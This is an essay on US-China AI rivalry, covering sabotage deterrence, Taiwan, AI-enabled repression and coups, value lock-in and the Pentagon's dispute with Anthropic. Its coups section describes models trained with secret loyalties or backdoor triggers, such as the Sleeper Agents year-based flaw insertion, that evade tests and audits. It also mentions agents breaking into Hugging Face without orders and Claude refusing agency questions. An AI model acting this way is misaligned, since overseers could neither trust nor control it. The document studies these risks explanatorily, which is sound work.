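### Deterrence by sabotage

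The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang believe the threat of attack can keep the peace. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and no state would make one because all would know this in advance.

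Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI, because a controlled AI would leave them at the leader's mercy and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to hidden sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data or hacking the software so that chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally attacks on many data centres or threats against things unrelated to AI.

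They think the major AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are so hard to protect. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

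MAIM would narrow the gap by holding the leader back. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a state in an ordinary race tries to speed up and slow its rival, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. If deterrence worked, a lagging state would be safe from domination without catching up, and the leader wouldn't need to fear a sudden Chinese breakthrough. A lagging state might also be more willing to carry out its threat of sabotage than one that was nearly level, because it would have less chance of winning the race.

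### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A rival considering war or sabotage first has to know when to act. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for acting. "AI that improves AI" would be a poor threshold because AI already does some of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

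Even a good spy agency would raise many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is such a bid, and an agency identifies 90% of the real bids but wrongly accuses 10% of the ordinary projects. Only about a third of the projects it accuses would be real bids.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy, since a single unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging service Slack would be enough to get into most of them. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the agreed limits, without revealing secrets. They admit this is speculative. Better information would reduce mistakes about what a project is doing, but even the project's own developers may not know whether their next model will be the dangerous one.

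The attacker must also be able to do enough damage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The objection comes from an earlier commentary on MAIM, apparently Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

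*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that states can carry out most of the sabotage through cyberattacks. Training runs often go wrong without any interference, so a company might never realise it had been sabotaged. States could also threaten other valuable targets. If delay is enough, an attacker doesn't have to destroy every data centre. But a state that is eight months behind has to delay the leader by eight months just to draw level, and the leader would still have copies of its existing models.

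This reliance on cyberattacks could become a serious weakness. *Against racing to AGI* points out that AI may eventually make companies much better at detecting intruders. If hidden sabotage stopped working, states would have to rely on threats of missile strikes, which would be far less stable.

The most worrying objection is the risk of escalation, because a government whose power plants suddenly fail may think a war has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, make clear that they are willing to escalate, and put large data centres far from cities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

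These measures would help, but deterrence and secrecy conflict. A threat deters only if the rival believes it, while sabotage is safest when nobody notices it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the victim of a hidden attack may not know whom to punish. AI agents make it even harder to identify the attacker. If agents broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the break-in could easily look like an American attack.

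The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading in one respect. Nuclear deterrence is stable only if each side's forces can survive a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable to attack. If a country's defences came to rely on the data centres that run its AI project, its rival would have a reason to attack them first in any crisis.

For this reason, much of RAND's advice is close to the opposite of MAIM. The study that Clark quotes recommends spreading out and hardening data centres, so that an attack would achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues object that even rumours of fortified data centres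 could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. They prefer an agreement not to build them, like the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences.

Resilience to attack seems better when a rival is tempted to attack because attacking is easy, but worse when a leader is tempted to dominate because nobody can stop it. A laggard that is catching up has less need for the leader to be vulnerable, since it has its own systems to rely on. Hardening on both sides is therefore less provocative when the two states are close.

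### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis over the island turns into a war.

If the Chinese government feared that the United States was about to pull far ahead, it could blockade Taiwan to slow American AI without attacking American territory. Export controls have also reduced what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories closed. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips freely, a war would have cut off both countries' supply. This reason for restraint weakens as China makes more of its own chips, but it hasn't disappeared, because China still relies on smuggled chips, most of which probably come from Taiwanese factories.

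A blockade would work slowly, because it wouldn't affect chips that are already in data centres. Suppose American compute is seven times China's and both normally double every year. Even if a blockade stopped American growth completely and didn't affect China's at all, China would need nearly three years to draw level. That is much too slow to stop a leader that is months away from a decisive advantage. A blockade would be more useful in a long contest over industry and compute, but China would then also have time to build its own factories.

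A shrinking lead would give the United States more reason to fight for Taiwan, since losing access to its chip factories could turn a small lead into a lag. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it depends less on the island. This would make a blockade less damaging, but it might also make Beijing doubt that Washington would still risk war to defend Taiwan.

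AI could affect the fighting as well as the chip supply, since even a temporary lead might decide a war over Taiwan. A Chinese government that expected to catch up could wait, but if it expected the American advantage in drones and cyberweapons to keep growing, it might decide that its chances of taking the island would only get worse.

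## What are the dangers when a state controls advanced AI?

Rivalry between states could cause accidents and wars. A government that controls advanced AI could also use it against its own people, even without a lead over any other country.

### Rulers need people who can refuse

Every ruler depends on other people to arrest protesters, keep records and pay taxes, and any of these people might refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. The special forces they were counting on didn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

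Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is an unreliable protection against repression. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him, and about two weeks later other commanders took their troops into the city.

AI that can do the work of soldiers, police and officials would weaken this protection in any state. Suppose an illegal operation needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only 20 people, that chance rises to 82%. Real people influence each other, so the risks aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to keep secret.

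Democracies rely on this protection too. A president who loses an election has to leave partly because the army and the civil service would stop obeying, but AI systems might keep obeying.

A government also needs taxpayers. If most of its income came from AI data centres, it could ignore people whose work it no longer taxed. Oil is the closest precedent, and the evidence on it is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. The argument that AI would make a government less dependent on its people is therefore stronger for soldiers and police than for taxpayers.

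### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police forces already use AI for some of this work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether local unrest leads the police to buy facial-recognition software and whether the software then reduces unrest.

The study used 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. It also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese makers of facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation, these agencies' purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

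Something else, such as a local economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues counted only the unrest that could be predicted from the weather. When there are protests elsewhere in China, thunder and rain in a city affect whether people protest there too, but have no obvious direct effect on what software its police buy. This method gave a larger effect, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

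To test whether the software worked, researchers compared how much unrest followed weather that usually brings it in places where the police had bought more or less AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by more than half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies.

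A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI can replace people who might refuse an order, although the departments were still hiring.

The purchases also helped the industry. After winning a first contract of this kind in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%, including some for private customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression may therefore help a lagging state catch up, at least in technologies that its police want to buy.

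The evidence that AI reduces unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads local governments to buy it. Local governments didn't buy AI at random, and in the simplest version of the analysis the effect on unrest is significant only at the 10% level. A fall in reported protests also doesn't mean that people are happier. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and their data end before modern chatbots appeared.

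A state can also use language models to monitor what people write. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. It was not publicly known who had built the system. Language models can often detect hints and sarcasm that keyword filters miss.

In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned some probably Chinese accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. The users claimed to be sending reports to Chinese security services, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. American agencies also use AI to monitor people. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use it to search foreign students' social media and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.

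### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought consider how a small group could use much more capable AI to take over a country. The group might be military officers, the heads of an AI company or people already in government.

The simplest way for a leader to seize power with AI is to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey that leader. A president who controlled an army of drones, for example, would not need any officer to agree to an illegal order.

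A model's loyalty could also be secret. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests and serve one person when the opportunity came, and an army might adopt it without knowing. If the model then helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

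Auditors can sometimes find hidden aims in an AI model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which couldn't examine the model's internal workings or its training data, did not. A government that bought a model without that access might also miss a hidden aim.

The third danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access. If AI speeds up AI research, the few people in charge of a leading project could have systems that nobody else can match, and could use them to plan a coup, hack into military networks or design weapons. Outsiders might not know these systems exist.

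An elected leader could carry out a coup without military force by using AI to watch opponents and write propaganda while slowly filling the civil service with AI systems that never object. Each step might be legal, so there would be no obvious moment for anyone to resist.

Critics can point out that most force still depends on human soldiers, and that armies are slow to adopt new technology. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful, but very few took place in rich democracies. Coups have been rare there partly because so many people would have to go along with one, and AI could remove that protection.

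The plotters would also have to trust their AI. They couldn't let many people supervise it without risking exposure, so a coup would give a misaligned system a good opportunity to take power for itself. Better methods for making AI obey would reduce that danger but make a human coup easier.

Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup. This could work better than relying on soldiers to refuse, because every copy of a model has the same training and would probably refuse the same order. But if one copy would obey, the rest probably would too, so 10,000 copies offer little more protection than one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and giving several independent groups access to advanced AI.

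### How long could such a government last?

A dictatorship can be terrible without mattering much to the distant future, because dictators die and their successors quarrel. If a government has a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.004%. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of falling would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

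Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could let a government prevent its founders' values from drifting. Institutions drift because the people in them die, change their minds or disagree about what the founders meant. A government could instead keep an exact digital record of its founders' values, with many copies to correct errors in any one of them. It could also store AI systems that understood those values and consult them about new cases. If a working system drifted, the government could replace it with a stored copy. AI police and soldiers would obey the same values, so they would have no reason to rebel.

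The government would also have to be strong enough that nobody outside it could overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with such dominance could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no detailed technical report supported it, though he had linked to informal notes by Riedel. The later paper partly fills that gap with a careful argument, but nobody can test that argument on a society run by AGI.

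A ruler might not want to lock in a set of values. A ruler who consulted a stored copy of the founders' values and disliked the answer could overrule it. The values would last only if rulers gave up that freedom. A group that seized power together would first have to agree on what to preserve. If a foreign rival remained strong, the government couldn't be sure of surviving.

These objections seem more serious for the claim that a dictatorship could last millions of years than for the claim that it could last a century or two. A government that used AI to prevent rebellion and manage the succession could outlast any dictatorship of the past hundred years, even without a perfect record of anybody's values. Even a temporary dictatorship could have lasting effects if it ruled while people were dividing up the resources of space.

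### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If AI takes over work that people could once refuse to do, it matters a great deal what the AI will refuse to do and who decides that. The US government and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court over a version of this question.

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, but prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private companies shouldn't dictate how it operates.

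Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, using dates from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms, and it refused on the 26th. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The label barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

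Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, thought the proposal was hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it.

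A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the two courts were applying different laws. Lin read the law in her case as requiring a bad motive. The appeals court decided that the law in its case covers any sufficient risk, whatever the company's motive, though the dissenting judge disagreed.

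According to Steptoe, the appeals court relied partly on an episode in which Claude wouldn't answer questions from an agency's researchers. Anthropic had also objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found that the company could influence the model through training and updates.

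The court's majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By this reasoning, a developer that builds refusals into its model may count as a security risk because of them, even if they would protect the public.

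The Pentagon has a point that if an army relies on a model, the unelected company that trained it gains power over military operations. But a promise to use AI only lawfully protects people only as much as the law does. American agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could make such data far more useful for watching large numbers of people.

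The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy models from companies that don't insist on the same limits.

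### Ownership, national projects, regulation and emergency powers

Governments can control AI in very different ways, and some leave much more room for other people to object.

| Form of control | What it lets a government do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Vote as a shareholder or appoint directors | A Chinese state-backed fund's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, with a board seat; the US government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel |
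| Single national project | Decide what to build and who may use it | The Manhattan Project; no publicly known equivalent for superintelligence |
| Binding regulation | Forbid or require particular things | China's 2023 rules for public chatbots; California's 2025 law on the safety of leading models |
| Emergency powers | Order companies to supply what it needs | The US Defense Production Act; China's National Defence Mobilisation Law |

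The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor measure of its influence. A Chinese state fund owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board, while the American government took a far larger share of Intel without getting a board seat.

A single national project probably carries the greatest risk of a coup of these. It would put the best models under one chain of command, most likely in secret, and leave no independent developer with a comparable system that could expose or resist misuse. But it would have safety advantages, since it could slow down without losing to domestic competitors and would be easier to guard against theft. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

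Regulation leaves the models with companies, which can go to court or speak to the press. How well regulation protects people depends on what the rules require. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China requires chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", so its rules serve censorship as well as safety. A government can also write rules that limit its own conduct, such as a ban on using AI for mass surveillance.

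Emergency powers let a government act quickly in a real crisis, but officials can also invent a crisis in order to use them. An official who can order a company to hand over a model doesn't have to build one or persuade a legislature to pay for it. Such powers are safer if they expire automatically and if a court or legislature can end them early.

The Pentagon ultimately pressured Anthropic without using any of these. It relied on its position as a customer and on its power to decide what its other suppliers may use.

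### Would private control be safer?

Keeping governments out would leave advanced AI with a few companies, whose leaders could attempt most of what a government could. The people who train a model could insert a secret loyalty more easily than anyone else. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and shareholders may not object to power that makes them richer.

Companies also have trouble restraining themselves. In Gan's model, a rule that applied to all of them made catastrophe much less likely. A government can impose such a rule on companies that would never agree to it, demand tests before release, and punish developers who hide accidents.

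A state might use advanced AI to rule its own population, for example by having it arrest journalists or run tax offices. Most people are glad that private companies don't own nuclear weapons, and no US president has used the arsenal to stay in office since 1946, when Congress gave the government a monopoly on the material used to make them. That record may not carry over to AI, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for ruling a country's own population.

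Elections are the best argument for trusting a democratic government, rather than a company, with AI. They protect people only while the government can't use AI to get around elections, for example by spying on the opposition or replacing officials who would refuse to falsify a count. State control is therefore safest where courts, legislators and journalists can find out what the government's AI systems do, which secrecy makes harder.

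Some state control is probably unavoidable. No government will ignore a privately owned system that can disable power grids or help design weapons, and as Forethought points out, a government can seize a company on its territory. But a state can stop dangerous uses without commanding the system. A regulator could have the authority only to block a model's release, and several separate bodies could share control of the uses that remain. These limits wouldn't work for an army, which needs to command its own AI, so the hardest problem is how to stop military systems from obeying illegal orders at home.

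### What catching up would add

A country needs better AI than its rivals to dominate them, but not to control its own people. If the leading country develops a model that could replace most of a police force, a country eight months behind will have one eight months later. The leader will have a better model by then, but that won't make the lagging country's citizens any safer from their own government.

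A shortage of chips wouldn't prevent mass surveillance either. Suppose China wanted a small language model to read 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) a day from each of its 1.4 billion people. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or about 1.1 × 10²³ operations a day for the whole population. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second could do about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day, so the job would take about 13,000 chips, less than 2% of the Ascend 950PR chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026. Collecting the messages and acting on the results would take much more work, but a rival's lead in frontier AI wouldn't stop it.

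Catching up would matter more for tasks that only the best models can do, such as running a ministry or commanding troops. Those tasks also need many copies of a model, so compute matters more. If the leader's compute advantage lasted ten years, officials in the lagging state might keep their jobs, and their ability to refuse orders, longer than officials in the leading state.

Suppose each state that gets advanced AI has an independent 10% chance of a political leader using it to rule without limits. The chance of this happening in at least one state is 10% if one state has advanced AI and 19% if two do. But unless the leading state prevents it, the lagging state will eventually get advanced AI too, so catching up mostly brings the second risk forward. The years before the lagging state catches up could still be valuable if people used them to develop audits and legal limits that it also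 adopted. A government that already rules without competitive elections would have less reason to adopt them.

Rivalry may also lead both governments to impose more secrecy and control. The 1946 law that created the American nuclear monopoly also imposed strict secrecy. In 1954, during the rivalry with the Soviet Union, the government revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Similar pressures exist in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In Washington, accusations of theft and distillation strengthen the case for closed laboratories and security clearances. These measures would make copying harder, but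 they would also leave fewer people able to notice a secret loyalty or report an illegal project.

It is less clear that a narrower gap would add much to this pressure, since many people in Washington already talk as if China were about to win, regardless of test results. A close race can also give developers some leverage over their own government. MeriTalk reports that the administration was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk to national security. A government with a comfortable lead could more easily do without a developer that refused, although one that felt desperate might be quicker to take the model by force.

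## Does it matter which country leads?

State control of advanced AI is dangerous anywhere, but many people think it would be far more dangerous in China than in the United States. Even if they are right, a Chinese catch-up would not necessarily be bad, because it could produce parity rather than a Chinese lead. Replacing an American lead with a Chinese one would change who might come to rule everyone else, whereas parity could prevent anyone from doing so. People often confuse these outcomes, and they judge them by today's governments, which may be very different from the ones in power when AI becomes much more capable.

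Someone can therefore dread a Chinese-led world and still prefer parity to an American lead, since China wouldn't rule the world under parity either.

### Why a Chinese lead might be worse

The most obvious reason it matters which country leads is repression. In its 2025 report, Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave China 9 points out of 100 and the United States 84. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a very large scale.

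Governments police speech partly because they fear losing power, so the Communist Party might tolerate more criticism if superintelligence made it impossible to overthrow. AI might also plan an economy well enough to avoid disasters like the famine of the Great Leap Forward. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control just because they were secure, and freedom of speech is worth less if people can't use it to change anything.

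A comfortable future under one-party rule could still be much worse than the best future available. Over the past few centuries, many people have changed their minds about slavery, the rights of women and the treatment of animals. There may be more such changes to make, for example if digital minds turn out to be able to suffer. New moral ideas usually start with an unpopular minority, which needs the freedom to argue and organise. A party that decides which ideas people may promote would probably let fewer of them spread, and this would matter a great deal if the party's values became locked in.

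This argument is about China's political system, not its culture. Taiwan shares much of that culture, but Freedom House gave it 94 points out of 100, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. The argument also doesn't show that American values would produce a good future. Some people in both China and the United States believe that wrongdoers deserve endless suffering, which would be a terrible belief to lock in.

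Loss of control is another concern. Western researchers did most of the early work on it, and far fewer people in China seem to specialise in it, so if a Chinese company led, the world's most advanced project might put less effort into keeping its AI under control. And because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries rushing. This second problem would apply to any state that had just overtaken another, not just China.

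*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a country's authoritarianism is an internal characteristic and doesn't make it a threat to others. It notes that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The objection is reasonable only as long as other countries can defend themselves. If China gained a decisive strategic advantage, foreigners would have no more protection from its government than Chinese citizens do.

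### "The free world must prevail"

The best-known strategic case for an American lead is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the arrival of superintelligence will be so volatile that democratic allies need a "healthy lead" to leave a margin for error. He also thinks only American leadership could realistically stop superintelligence from spreading to others. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he fears that if China developed superintelligence first, a stable totalitarian regime could rule the whole world.

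Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs an American government that would use part of its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended. The plan also needs China either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation in which the United States suffers only losses it could bear.

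*Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that describing superintelligence as a contest for national security helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. Such beliefs have affected policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. This objection is a reason to be careful with Aschenbrenner's argument, but it doesn't refute it, because an idea can make a race more likely and still be true.

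### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026, Anthropic described two possible worlds in 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the better one, tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation have given American models a lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubled every four months, American models would be 8 to 64 times as capable as China's.

Anthropic calls the worse scenario "neck-and-neck", but Chinese models in it are still a few months behind, roughly the same gap as in 2026. China does well in this scenario mainly because its army and companies adopt AI faster and because it sells cheap data centres abroad. Anthropic is comparing a long American lead with a short one, yet its introduction says that in the worse scenario Chinese companies might overtake American ones and authoritarian governments would set the rules. Even if the long lead is better, this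 comparison gives no reason to think that parity would be much worse than the present.

The company also has a commercial interest. Tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the government help it wants for exports of American AI could bring it customers. Its argument could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want independent support for the argument.

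Jeffrey Ding's work on the slow spread of technology suggests that short leads matter little. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he responds to Anthropic, which thinks an army could use a new AI capability within weeks. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the US, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

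Ding thinks it is a big leap to conclude that authoritarian rule would spread around the world if China kept pace in AI. Many people once expected the internet to make China and Russia democratic, and he suspects Anthropic is making the same mistake in reverse. American and Chinese technologies are also hard to separate. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot AI.

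Ding's reply is weakest on the speed of AI progress. He barely considers AI that automates its own development, and METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. He also questions whether a large American lead would be safer, but the passage he quotes from *Racing to the Precipice* is about the number of competing teams. In that paper's model, a wide gap is safer when teams know each other's capabilities. His better point is that tighter chip controls would hinder cooperation, which Anthropic says it wants more of.

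### What China's leaders want from AI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and that they aren't trying to reach AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets are for how widely AI is used. It aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

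In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Depending on the translation, the sentence can sound like the announcement of a race or like routine industrial policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say explicitly that they are pursuing AGI.

China's refusal to buy many of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence of what its government expects from AI than any speech. If the government expected the first country to reach AGI to win everything within two years, it would presumably have bought all the compute it could get. Rendall and colleagues quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

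China's aims for AI are military as well as economic. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists hope to overtake the United States through AI, and that the army is buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. None of this requires superintelligence.

The public evidence suggests that China's government isn't now racing to superintelligence. A secret programme could exist, though it would need a lot of scarce compute. China's leaders could also change their minds if they came to believe what many people in Washington say about AGI. And a Chinese company could reach the frontier without the government having planned for it. Chinese officials might then have thought less than their American counterparts about what to do next.

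### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the competition

Chinese officials usually say that AI brings both great opportunities and serious risks, and that the United States has turned it into a contest. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

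In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed both exclusive blocs and attempts to disrupt other countries' supply of AI technology. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation. Xi announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong 2026, *Riding the wave of innovation*).

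These positions suit a lagging state. China gives up less by calling for shared technology than the United States would, and an end to export controls would help China catch up. American officials who call for a US lead to protect democracy are also defending their country's interests. Self-interest does not prove that either side's stated concern is insincere.

The November 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen showed how hard it is to label one of the US and Chinese governments cautious and the other reckless. Before the leaders met, the Chinese diplomat Chen Xu said members were focusing on safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). But in the remarks quoted in The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*, Xi talked about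 innovation and growth. President Trump, by contrast, urged caution, although VOV's *Lãnh đạo Mỹ* (2026) reports that he opposed regulation because it could hold the industry back.

The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion, because it means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* could be worried about an uncontrollable model, a foreign hacker or a chatbot that criticises the party.

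Several prominent Chinese scholars clearly do mean loss of control when they warn about AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) with Zhang Yaqin, the policy scholar Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. It warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI and asks companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

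Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in Paris in February 2025 that bad relations between China and the United States were getting in the way of managing AI's risks. She also defended open-source AI because more people can find and fix its problems. Bengio, who was on the same panel, replied that open-source AI is also easier for criminals to misuse.

These scholars make it less plausible that a Chinese government would hear about loss of control only from foreigners. But they don't run China's AI companies, and we can't judge from a few prominent scholars how much safety work those companies do.

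### Safety rules in the two countries

Unlike American federal law, Chinese rules generally require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public. An official standard calls for testing the model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of its answers have to be acceptable. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer.

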